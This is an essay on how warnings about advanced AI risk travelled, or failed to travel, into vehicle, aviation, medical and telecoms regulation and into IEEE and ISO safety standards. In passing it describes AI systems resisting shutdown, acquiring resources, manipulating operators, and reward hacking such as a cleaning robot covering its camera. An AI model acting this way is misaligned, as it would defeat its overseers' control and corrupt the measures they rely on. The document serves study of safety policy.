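# How warnings about advanced AI reached the regulators of vehicles, aviation, medicine and telecoms

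## The warnings, the regulators, and how to tell whether an idea has travelled

Advanced AI risk is the danger that very capable, general AI systems escape human control or cause harm on a very large scale. A handful of computer scientists and philosophers had discussed it for decades before a public campaign about it began in about 2014. Researchers, campaigning groups and eventually the heads of AI companies wrote books and signed open letters and statements. In the same years, manufacturers were building AI into cars, aircraft, medical devices and telecoms networks, which all had their own regulators.

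The people who issued the warnings mostly addressed AI laboratories and national governments, while the regulators mostly wrote for carmakers, airlines, device makers and network operators. Comparing the two groups' documents can help show whether ideas passed from one to the other. Similar concerns alone don't prove it, because two institutions can worry about similar things without either having heard of the other.

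### The public warnings

Five texts brought the warning to a wide audience.

- 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human intellect. Bostrom argued that such a machine could pursue a badly chosen goal with great skill, that its makers might get no second chance to correct it, and that researchers should work out how to control it before anyone builds it.
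- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter asking for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The text is the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed at the outset, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The total later passed 11,000.
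- January 2017: The same institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) described as the sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. Out of it came 23 principles, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The last five concern the long term. They ask for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on AI that can improve or copy itself.
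- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they would not, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, also wanted outside audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm, and new public authorities "dedicated to AI".
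- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

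The requests grew stronger over time. In 2015 the signatories wrote only of "potential pitfalls" and counted autonomous vehicles among their field's successes. Eight years later many researchers were asking laboratories to stop work. The one-sentence statement was the gravest of the texts and, deliberately, the least specific. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found the most severe risks hard to raise, and the short text was meant to open up discussion. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute has more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

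None of these letters and statements contains a request to a vehicle, aviation, medical or telecoms regulator. The March 2023 letter called for regulation, but by bodies that did not yet exist. If the warnings reached the existing regulators, someone must have passed them on.

### What regulators and standards bodies do

A sector regulator is a public body with legal power over one industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and can ground a fleet. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new medicine or a high-risk medical device. Telecoms regulators license operators and share out radio frequencies. A regulator's statutory remit is the set of matters the law allows it to deal with, and officials who act outside it will probably lose in court.

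Much of the technical detail in the rules comes from standards bodies, which are organisations, often private, whose experts agree technical standards. Many of those experts work for the companies that will have to meet the standards. Regulators may then adopt a standard or cite it. RTCA, a private American organisation, publishes the document that makers of aircraft software generally follow, and the FAA accepts compliance with it as one way to satisfy the law. An idea can therefore enter an industry's rules through a committee of engineers years before any official writes it down.

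Both kinds of body assess risk by starting with a defined product, such as a braking system or a heart monitor. They ask what it is for, in what conditions it will operate, and how it can fail, how often, and how badly. For large passenger aircraft, FAA guidance puts the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure condition at about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work towards this very strict target by breaking the aircraft down into systems, estimating the failure rate of each, and adding backups until the combined rate is low enough.

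The warnings provide almost none of the information this procedure requires. The product is a future system that nobody has designed. Its use is whatever people, or the system itself, might choose. No failure rate can be calculated because there are no past cases to count and, on the gravest accounts, the first would leave no survivors. The March 2023 letter describes systems that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control". A certification engineer would probably take that as a reason to refuse approval, but it would not help much in estimating a hazard.

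Research on official language suggests that this mismatch has institutional causes. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 texts about AI from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They separated a language of threat, with a clear adversary or existential danger, urgency and exceptional measures, from a language of risk, with diffuse causes of harm, monitoring and safety margins. The language a government body used seemed to depend on its mandate and structure. The technical organisations tended to present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. The government texts came from the White House and departments such as State and Homeland Security, so applying the finding to car or device regulators is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one because such regulators have even narrower mandates and the law gives them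 few exceptional measures to take.

### Policy transfer

Political scientists speak of "policy transfer" when ideas, rules or wording developed in one setting are used in another. David Dolowitz and David Marsh coined the term in 1996. They were reacting to two bodies of earlier work, according to Benson and Jordan (2011) in *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?* The first mapped how policies spread between American states but said little about the process. The second, which came later, studied "lesson drawing", in which officials freely and rationally look around for something that works. Dolowitz and Marsh wanted a term that also covered cases where one government or international body pushes a policy on another. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) kept the definition broad, including ideas and institutions as well as policies, and allowing the source to be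 in the past.

Their 1996 article is organised as a set of questions, which Benson and Jordan go through in turn. One is who transfers policy. The original answer was elected officials, political parties, civil servants, pressure groups, supranational institutions, and experts or "policy entrepreneurs", meaning people who invest their own effort in promoting a policy. Later researchers added think tanks, corporations and networks of campaigners. Another question is what they transfer, which may be a goal, a rule's content, an administrative technique, an institution, an ideology, a concept, or a negative lesson about what to avoid. Scholars often call the transfer of laws and instruments "hard" and the transfer of ideas "soft". Transfer of the early AI warnings could only be soft, because there was no law yet to copy. The March 2023 letter added some harder content, such as audits and certification.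 Soft transfer is quick and common, but ideas that arrive this way much less often end up in binding rules.

Transfer also ranges from voluntary, where officials unhappy with their present rules look for better ones, to coerced, where a government imposes its policy on a weaker government. Evans, in *Policy transfer in critical perspective*, places "negotiated" transfer in between, as when a lender makes a reform the condition of a loan. Benson and Jordan point out that the European Union is hard to classify, because member states must carry out common policies but first approve them in the Council of Ministers. A sector regulator is usually coerced by its own national government, through a statute or an instruction like those that several governments issued after the 2023 warnings.

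The last question is how much of the original survives. Dolowitz and Marsh distinguished copying, emulation, combination and inspiration, and Evans gives a British example of each. Gordon Brown's tax credit for working families copied an American one. In emulation, officials treat a foreign policy as the best standard and design their own with it in mind, as they did with American policy when designing English crime policy under New Labour. Combination is the most typical. The New Deal for Young People, a welfare programme, mixed elements from Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States with earlier British schemes. Inspiration is the loosest, as when health officials met the head of Formula 1 to discuss what emergency departments might learn from pit stops.

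Most of this literature is about one country borrowing from another, but Evans's definition also covers knowledge that moves between sectors, as it did with the pit stops and as it does when an idea from AI research appears in a rule about aircraft. Evans requires the learning to be intentional and to lead to action. The analyst must also identify the agent who carried the idea, along with their beliefs, resources and aims. These requirements are worth keeping because, as Benson and Jordan observe, the concept has grown so broad that almost any movement of knowledge could qualify. By that standard, any regulator's mention of "AI risk" would count as a success for the campaigners.

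### Framing and official attention

An idea can reach regulators in a changed form. The concept of a frame helps describe such changes. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some parts of it and makes them prominent. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement, and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the cold war, which presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

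Entman also stresses what frames leave out, and draws on an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some 72 per cent took the certain option. When the experimenters said instead that 400 people would die under that option, only 22 per cent took it, because the wording drew attention to the deaths rather than the people saved.

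The four functions let readers compare a warning with a regulator's text line by line. The table sets the March 2023 letter beside a typical regulatory account of automated driving.

| Function | The March 2023 letter | A vehicle regulator's usual account |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Loss of control over civilisation, among other harms | Crashes, injuries and deaths on the road |
| Cause | A race between laboratories to build systems that nobody understands | Software that misreads the road, or a driver who trusts it too much |
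| Moral judgement | Unelected technology leaders should not take such decisions | The manufacturer answers for a defective product |
| Remedy | A pause, then audits and new AI authorities | Testing, incident reports and recalls |

Both columns are about AI that does something its makers did not intend. Almost everything else differs, and a reader who knew only the right-hand column would have no reason to think about superintelligence. Entman notes that a frame need not perform all four functions. The May 2023 sentence names a problem and ranks its importance, but gives no cause and no way to reduce the risk. That probably made it easier to sign, and it also left officials free to supply a cause and a remedy that they already knew. Vocabulary also steers officials towards familiar ideas. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's argument that once a term is widely accepted, people who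 use a different one risk losing credibility or not being understood. An engineer who brings up "superintelligence" in a committee that speaks of hazards and failure rates runs that risk.

Officials also have to notice an issue, and the standard account of how they do comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon pictured three streams that are usually separate: problems competing for attention, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and a policy entrepreneur can attach a favoured solution to a problem that people in power suddenly care about. The months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 look like such a window, and the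 campaigners of 2023 look like entrepreneurs. The main complaint against the account is that it is easy to apply to almost anything, and DeLeo and colleagues cite a review which found that scholars share Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. The account helps explain why officials paid attention in a given year, but it is much less useful for explaining what they then wrote.

### Evidence that an idea has travelled

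An idea's channel is the route by which it reaches a regulator. A channel can be a text, a person, a government order, a law, an incident such as a crash, or a request from industry. Five kinds of evidence, ranging roughly from strong to weak, can reveal a channel.

Shared wording is the strongest evidence that an idea has travelled, provided that the words are unusual. One of the Asilomar principles is that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", which any aviation engineer might have written in 1975. Another is that strict controls should apply to systems that "recursively self-improve". If that phrase appeared in an aviation rule, it would almost certainly have come from people who worry about advanced AI. Ordinary safety language can also pass from regulation into warnings about AI. To support its demand for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable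 doubt", the March 2023 letter cited a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI should pose no "unreasonable safety risk". American vehicle safety law has used "unreasonable risk" since 1966.

A citation is the next sign that an idea has travelled. An official who cites Bostrom's book in a footnote has come across the argument, or at least knows that it exists. But a regulator can cite an alarming book in the background chapter of a consultation paper and then propose rules that would read the same without it, so distinctive wording in the rule itself is stronger evidence.

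An explicit order from a president, a minister or a legislature shows where the pressure came from and when. It doesn't by itself show which idea the politicians passed on. Politicians alarmed by talk of extinction may still ask an agency to report on fraud or biased software, because the agency can act on those problems.

An overlap in people is even weaker evidence that an idea has travelled. Someone who signed an open letter may later join a standards committee and never raise the letter's concerns there. The signatories of the 2015 letter include Elon Musk of Tesla and the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips go into cars, but this does not show that either company's dealings with vehicle regulators had anything to do with superintelligence. Showing that would require minutes or a submission in which the signatory makes the argument.

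Timing is the weakest evidence of all. Since 2014, almost every new rule has followed a recent warning. Anything regulators did in 2023 also has another obvious possible cause, since ChatGPT had just put a capable AI system in front of millions of people, including officials. Timing can rule out a transfer if the rule came before the warning, but it cannot establish one by itself because it does not identify who carried the idea.

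### Three outcomes

Suppose a national railway authority decides in 2024 to write guidance on AI in signalling, and a campaigner sends it the extinction statement with a covering letter.

The authority takes up the warning when it both names the danger and acts on it. For example, it might state in its guidance that a very capable general system could work around its operators' limits, and therefore require a cut-off switch that the system cannot reach. An authority that mentions extinction in its foreword but does nothing further has only acknowledged the warning.

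A regulator reframes a warning when it treats it as a hazard the regulator already handles. For example, railway guidance might open with a campaigner's concern about AI "behaving unpredictably", then deal only with software that misreads signals in fog and recommend better test data. This may be excellent guidance for railway safety, but it has changed the problem, the cause and the remedy, and it no longer addresses the original concern about a general system that evades its operators.

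The authority ignores the warning if it had occasion to address it and did not. Here it would have asked the public for comments on all risks from AI, received the campaigner's letter, and published eighty pages without mentioning the subject of the warning.

### Two traps

A sector may have reached the same idea by itself, and aviation is the clearest case. Psychologists and accident investigators were studying pilots who lost track of their own automation decades before *Superintelligence*. In 1992 an Airbus flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. An aviation official who writes today about automation that does what it was told and not what its operators wanted sounds much like an AI safety researcher,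 but may never have read any AI safety research.

Evans distinguishes policy transfer from convergence, in which policies become similar without anyone intending it. Bennett (1997), in *Understanding ripple effects*, examined why many countries adopted ombudsmen, freedom of information laws and data protection laws. Two of the explanations treat these as by-products of modernisation, through the growth of the state or the spread of democracy. On those accounts, countries with similar problems may reach similar answers without copying one another. The practical check is to look at what people in the sector wrote before 2014. If the idea is already there, only distinctive wording or a citation can show that the warnings added anything.

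When a regulator doesn't mention advanced AI risk, the reason is often the limits of its legal powers rather than complacency or a judgement that the risk is small. A medical regulator, for example, has power over products with a medical purpose, and a laboratory training a general model has not yet made one. Officials may never have come across the idea, may have found no way to turn it into a rule within their powers, or may have considered it and decided against it. Only in the last case have they judged the warning. Telling these cases apart takes further evidence, such as a reply to a public comment, a request to the legislature for wider powers, or a passage in which the agency explains that a topic is someone else's responsibility.

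## From 2016: AI safety research enters engineering standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the world's largest professional organisation for engineers, and its standards association produced the Wi-Fi standard. In early 2016 the association launched an initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems, which released a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public comment that December. The draft had sections on personal data, law, jobs and weapons. It also had a full chapter on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level in several areas.

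AI safety research reached engineers in two ways. In the first and more direct, people who worked on advanced AI risk joined a committee and wrote the IEEE chapter themselves. In the second, researchers named particular ways a learning system can go wrong, and engineers who had never thought about superintelligence could use those terms.

### What the IEEE chapter recommended

The committee started from the premise that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. It cited Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky (a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California) and a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues for the idea that a system with a badly specified objective can do harm while working exactly as built. It also cited Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the argument that a sufficiently capable system will by default try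 to acquire resources and preserve itself, because both are useful for almost any goal.

The committee's first recommendation was that research teams cultivate a "safety mindset", a phrase it adapted from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Security engineers habitually ask how someone could break a system, and the committee wanted AI researchers to look for unintended behaviour in the same spirit. It then set teams five goals:

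- contribute to research on known safety problems, including those in the Amodei paper;
- make systems transparent enough for their operators to follow the reasoning;
- build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe;
- ensure that systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar situations or a sudden gain in their own capability;
- make systems "corrigible", which means that they accept shutdown and modification by their operators and do not resist.

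The committee also thought that developers would find it hard to add safety late, and gave an example from programming. The designers of the C language chose a compact way of marking where a piece of text ends, which saved memory but left C programs open to buffer overflows. Decades later, these were still among the most common and damaging software weaknesses. The committee therefore asked for AI that is "safe by design". Its test was whether the system, if everything went to plan, would still be safe without its boxes, tripwires and monitors. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators fails this test even if its restrictions stop it. The committee still wanted developers to install the restrictions, but as a backup.

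The committee also wanted review boards for projects that aim at very capable systems, like those that oversee medical research. Some events would trigger a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible. The committee wanted researchers to be able to report poor safety practice at their laboratory without retribution. The chapter closes with Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only "for the benefit of all humanity".

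The chapter is among the best evidence that ideas from AI safety research reached engineering standards. It lists rapid self-improvement as a trigger for review, which no conventional engineering standard of the period would have done, and its citations show clearly where the ideas came from. But its recommendations are for AI research teams and the institutions that employ them, as the earlier warnings mostly were, so a maker of brakes or heart monitors would have found little to do differently.

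Elsewhere in the same draft, ideas moved the other way, from regulated industries to AI. The committee on design methods recommended that software record how it reached its results, on the model of an aircraft's flight data recorder, and the committee's reading list includes an article called "An FDA for Algorithms".

### Who wrote it

The IEEE draft lists six members of the AGI committee. Three held posts at organisations concerned with advanced AI risk.

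| Member | Affiliation given in the draft |
|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon (co-chair) | Chief operating officer, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Richard Mallah (co-chair) | Director of AI projects, Future of Life Institute; also at a software company |
| Carrick Flynn | Research assistant, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (Bostrom's institute) |
| Paul Christiano | PhD student, University of California, Berkeley |
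| Bart Selman | Professor of computer science, Cornell University |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Associate professor, University of Louisville |

The connection is closer than the university affiliations suggest. Christiano wrote the Amodei paper with five other people, and Yampolskiy had published on confining dangerous AI and on review boards for AGI research. The chapter cites work by both, which is stronger evidence than an overlap in people because it shows that members put their own research into the text.

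They served on several committees. Mallah also chaired the group on autonomous weapons and sat on the initiative's executive committee. Three researchers from Cambridge centres that study existential risk and the future of intelligence worked on the general principles. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was on the committee about building human values into machines.

The IEEE committees were not difficult to join. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired the general principles committee, wrote in a blog post two days after publication that the committees worked mostly by telephone to a demanding timetable, and that anyone who cared about the issues could ask to join (Winfield 2016, *Ethically Aligned Design*). People from the United Nations and the US State Department took part. Policy entrepreneurs do well under such conditions, but the same openness limited what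 they gained, because a text that volunteers write in under a year does not bind anyone. The IEEE issued later versions with a notice that they did not represent its official position.

### The chapter's disappearance

The initiative heard from several sources versions of the objection that writing about superintelligence in an engineering document produces hype and fear. In the 2016 draft, its own economics committee listed the media's misinterpretation of AI as a problem. In November 2017 Satoshi Tadokoro, president of the IEEE's robotics society, welcomed some new standards projects and said that "incorrect information from fiction and imagination" had entered the public debate, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *New Standards Projects IEEE Ethics Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2017). A month later Karen Rivoire, a human resources specialist, commented on the second draft. Her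 comment, included in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, argues that fear-mongering does not work, as sustainability campaigners had learned, and asks for an end to pictures of "robots taking over".

Neither Tadokoro nor Rivoire singled out the AGI chapter, a sober text that begins with the possibility of unprecedented prosperity and does not dwell on killer robots. Still, the complaint has some force in a standards body, because engineers there have to agree before they can publish, and a subject that many of them associate with films is easy to postpone.

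The second draft, of December 2017, kept the chapter in a weaker form. The chapter's title now referred to "Alleged Artificial General Intelligence", and the editors grouped the subject with weapons, emotional machines and mixed reality under "Future Technology Concerns". In 2016 the committee had stated as fact that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as capability grows. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the second draft attributes this to "some theories". It keeps one strong claim, that developers probably cannot align every AGI design with human interests.

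The word "alleged" may be less significant than it seems, because the same summary also refers to the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of intelligent systems in general. The editors may have been sceptical more widely about what machines can be said to do. The IEEE had also received more than 200 pages of comments on the first draft, and any of its other committees could have asked for the change.

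The first formal edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in 2019 without a chapter on AGI. According to its acknowledgements, the editors could not include chapters from the committees on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality "for timing reasons". Those chapters could appear in a later version or another publication once they had passed review and the IEEE had accepted them. Bourgon and Mallah still chaired the AGI committee, and Mallah was still on the executive committee.

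The explanation is plausible, since it covers three chapters and two of them had nothing to do with superintelligence. The fourth "future" subject, emotional machines, made the deadline. But the explanation is incomplete, because the initiative had planned for its committees to vote on every recommendation before the final edition, and contested chapters take longer to pass. "Timing" could therefore mean a late manuscript or an unresolved disagreement.

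The eight general principles in the 2019 edition cover human rights, transparency, accountability and misuse. The introduction still mentions possible negative long-term effects on society, but the edition has no chapter on a capable system that resists its operators.

### A standard for failing safely

The initiative also set out to produce formal standards. The project closest in subject to the AGI chapter was P7009, on fail-safe design. A fail-safe mechanism puts a system into a harmless state when something goes wrong. For example, a railway signal turns red when it loses power.

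The IEEE approved the project in June 2017 and expected about 30 people to work on it. The authorisation form, IEEE's *P7009* (2017), describes a standard with procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The standard would also give developers clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations". A reader of the AGI chapter might see corrigibility in this. The first chair, Danit Gal, had some connection with AI safety research, since the profile page *Danit Gal*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, lists Gal as an associate fellow.

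The form describes a different problem, though, which comes from systems that "remain operational after an intended or unintended malfunction". In the AGI chapter, a system can be dangerous without malfunctioning. It runs perfectly but pursues the wrong objective, and it may resist being switched off because that would prevent it from reaching the objective. An engineer who designs for malfunction assumes that the machine will not work against the off switch.

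As the project went on, the working group continued to treat failure as a matter of malfunction. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard Towards Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck, Laura Pullum and colleagues, including Gal, describes the group's progress. It traces failures to the natural stresses of the operating environment, a system's inadequate model of that environment, and worn components. The inadequate model is quite close to one of the problems that AI safety researchers had named, but wear is far from their concerns.

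The working group also published its evidence base, a list of literature that had grown to 505 sources by the version released with the standard. *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the list by Wallace, the group's later chair, gives the search terms used to compile it. They include "fail-safe", "anomaly", "tolerable", "reliability" and "ALARP" (a British test under which a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable), but not "reward", "alignment", "shutdown" or "superintelligence". The older entries in the list itself, *7009X EB*, include a 2004 taxonomy of dependable computing and a 2005 survey of how robots monitor their own actions.

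These search terms are good evidence of the vocabulary the group thought in, but weaker evidence of what it read, because "safe" was also a search term and would have caught many AI safety papers. Wallace also warns that a source could be listed without having influenced the standard.

The group had hoped to finish by October 2019. Balloting ran from November 2023 to March 2024, and the standard appeared in July 2024 as IEEE (2024), number 7009-2024. It is free to download. In November 2024 the IEEE approved a follow-on project about how to intervene when an autonomous system behaves anomalously. By the definitions used for regulators, the outcome is a reframing, because a document on the ethics of AI that discussed machines resisting shutdown led to a family of standards in which the one on shutting machines down treats the machine as faulty.

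Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, had raised the further difficulty in the IEEE consultation of 2018 that stopping is not always safe. An aircraft's flight management system that shuts down in the air can cause an accident, so it has to keep running in a backup or degraded mode. AI safety researchers want the most capable systems to stop when told to, but aviation engineers often fear that a system will stop. Any general rule about accepting shutdown would have to deal with both concerns, which may be one reason engineers prefer to write such rules for one type of machine at a time.

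### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The second route began with the paper that the AGI committee had cited. In *Concrete problems in AI safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described accidents that could arise from poor design in real machine learning systems. They acknowledged the debate about superintelligence but thought that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office.

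The robot uses reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The designers choose the reward, but they cannot easily state or measure what they want, which causes three of the five problems.

**Negative side effects.** The robot's reward depends on moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in the way. Since the reward does not mention vases, the fastest route goes through it. The designers could list everything the robot must not break, but no list would be complete. A more general remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the room, so that the robot maximises something like:

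reward for the task − λ × (difference from how the room would otherwise have been)

Here λ sets how much weight the designers give to disturbance. If λ is too low, the robot breaks the vase, and if it is too high, the robot does nothing. The comparison is also hard to define. A robot that tries to keep the room exactly as it was may obstruct the people who work there.

**Reward hacking.** Suppose the robot earns reward for seeing no mess. It could get a perfect score without cleaning the office by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Side effects come from what the designers left out of the reward, whereas in reward hacking the system exploits the way they measure success. A more capable system will probably find more ways to do this.

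**Scalable oversight** is the problem of training a system well when people can check only a small fraction of what it does. The owner of a cleaning robot wants an office that would pass a careful inspection lasting hours, but nobody will carry one out after every shift. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a mobile phone that someone has dropped, and it cannot ask about every object. The paper's abstract uses the term "scalable supervision", but "scalable oversight" became the usual name.

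**Safe exploration.** A system that learns by trial and error may try something harmful. A cleaning robot can usefully experiment with mopping techniques, for example, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Designers can let the system make its worst mistakes in a simulator, or restrict its experiments to situations from which it can recover.

In an example of **distributional shift**, the robot learned in an office and now works on a factory floor, where some of its habits are dangerous. Statisticians describe the training data as a joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y, which they can split as p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x). Here p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. The factory contains objects that the robot rarely or never saw in the office, which changes p(x). It may also contain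 a familiar-looking bottle that now holds acid, so the same image calls for a different response, which changes p(y | x). In both cases, the robot can be wrong and show no sign of doubt.

None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" requires a superintelligent machine, but each becomes more serious as AI becomes more capable. In a powerful enough system, reward hacking becomes the danger Bostrom described, a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal with great skill. The six researchers had in effect recast warnings about advanced AI as engineering problems before any engineer or regulator could. A safety engineer could read the paper as a list of hazards and finish it without learning why some researchers were worried about losing control of AI altogether.

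### The same problems in safety documents

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of keeping the risk from malfunctioning control systems acceptably low. Its central standard, IEC 61508, dates from the late 1990s, and the tables in its software part list AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" at every safety level but the lowest. By the late 2010s manufacturers wanted to use machine learning in safety functions anyway, and they needed guidance on how to argue that it was safe.

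Two of the main international standards bodies responded in January 2024 with *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a technical report that informs engineers but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to Class I, but they need additional methods for Class II. They have no known way to show that Class III technology is safe enough, and an advanced general system would presumably fall into that class.

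Its successor, *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. *AMLAS* (2021), from the University of York, is a six-stage method, running from setting the scope to deployment, for building the assurance case for a machine learning component. An assurance case is structured evidence that the component is safe enough for a stated use. *ISO/PAS 8800*, published in December 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles.

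The table shows how the IEEE draft and three of these documents cover the five problems. For those three documents, it is based on clause headings and stages, which show what the committees considered separate subjects.

| Problem | IEEE draft, 2016 (cites *Concrete Problems*) | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An objective "incorrectly or imprecisely specified" | No heading; the nearest is on vague specifications | No stage; system hazards are an input to the method | No heading; hazards defined at the level of the vehicle |
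| Reward hacking | Attempts "to gain control over its reward channel" | A heading with this name | No stage | No heading |
| Scalable oversight | Only a related idea, "scalable AI control" | No heading; the nearest is on the level of automation and control | No stage | No heading |
| Safe exploration | "unsafe exploration" | A heading with this name | No stage | No heading |
| Distributional shift | "distributional shift" | "Data drift" and "concept drift" | Data must be relevant to the operating domain | Clauses on data and on measures during operation |

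One hypothesis is that distributional shift entered engineering standards because it matched something engineers already worried about, while reward hacking and oversight did not enter because they matched no existing concern. The last row supports the first half of this hypothesis, since every document deals with the possibility that a system will meet conditions it did not learn from. Engineers had always asked what conditions a product was meant to work in, and for automated vehicles they called those conditions the operational design domain. For example, the makers of a model trained on sunny roads can't vouch for how it will drive in snow.

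Distributional shift is a poor marker of influence from AI safety research, because other fields had already described it. Statisticians were writing about "covariate shift", a change in the distribution of inputs alone, by 2000, and computer scientists had been writing about "concept drift" since the 1980s. *TR 5469* uses this older vocabulary in its headings, and would very likely include the idea even if nobody had written *Concrete Problems*.

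The second half of the hypothesis fails in one place. *TR 5469* does have a heading for reward hacking, next to safe exploration, in a part about systems that learn from their environment. Familiarity cannot explain this, and a better explanation is the type of learning each document has to cover. A system can hack a reward only if it learns from one. *TR 5469* surveys AI technology in general, including reinforcement learning. *AMLAS* was written for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and typically stops learning before it is put into use. The models that recognise pedestrians in cars are mostly of this kind. They do not explore, and they have no reward to hack once they are on the road. In 2025 Calum Imrie and colleagues adapted the method as *AMLAS-RL*, because the original did not directly apply to reinforcement learning.

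Scalable oversight fared worst, and the word "oversight" may have caused confusion. To a safety engineer, it means a person who watches the machine at work and can intervene, which standards already cover at length. Amodei and colleagues meant the feedback that a system receives in training, and whether people can give enough of it. An engineer could reasonably think that existing rules on human supervision covered the subject, but those rules do not help when the system's work is too extensive or too difficult for the supervisor to check.

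The move from *TR 5469* to *TS 22440* matters because it could turn guidance into requirements. In a technical report, a passage on reward hacking is guidance for engineers. If a similar passage became a requirement, a manufacturer would have to produce evidence that its system does not exploit flaws in its own measure of success, and an assessor could reject the product without that evidence.

### Whether the engineers got there first

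Functional safety engineers may have reached most of these ideas without help from AI safety researchers. In *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, the UK's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems and attributed 44 per cent of them mainly to faulty specifications. In those cases the system did what was specified, but the specification was wrong or incomplete, a problem closely related to giving an AI system the wrong objective. About a fifth of the incidents came from changes made after the system entered service, which is one way that machines end up operating in conditions their designers did not plan for.

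In the comments to the IEEE, Vlad argued that autonomous systems are a subset of automated ones, so engineers should extend their existing rules, which rest on decades of experience and on accidents that people "paid dearly" for. Vlad pointed out that fail-safe design was already widely used and did not need reinventing in the draft. Vlad also cited a principle from European railways that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, also supports this view, since it was written with sensors and traffic in mind.

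This reading is probably right for side effects and distributional shift, or at least the documents give no reason to prefer another. It is less convincing for reward hacking. Conventional hazard analysis has no category for a component that searches for a fault in its specification and gets better at exploiting it, as a system that hacks its reward does. A faulty specification in a chemical plant, by contrast, stays as the designers wrote it until someone corrects it. The term "reward hacking" is also distinctive, and *Concrete Problems* did more than any other paper to make it common. By 2024, though, it was ordinary vocabulary in machine learning, and a committee member could have picked it up from a textbook or a colleague.

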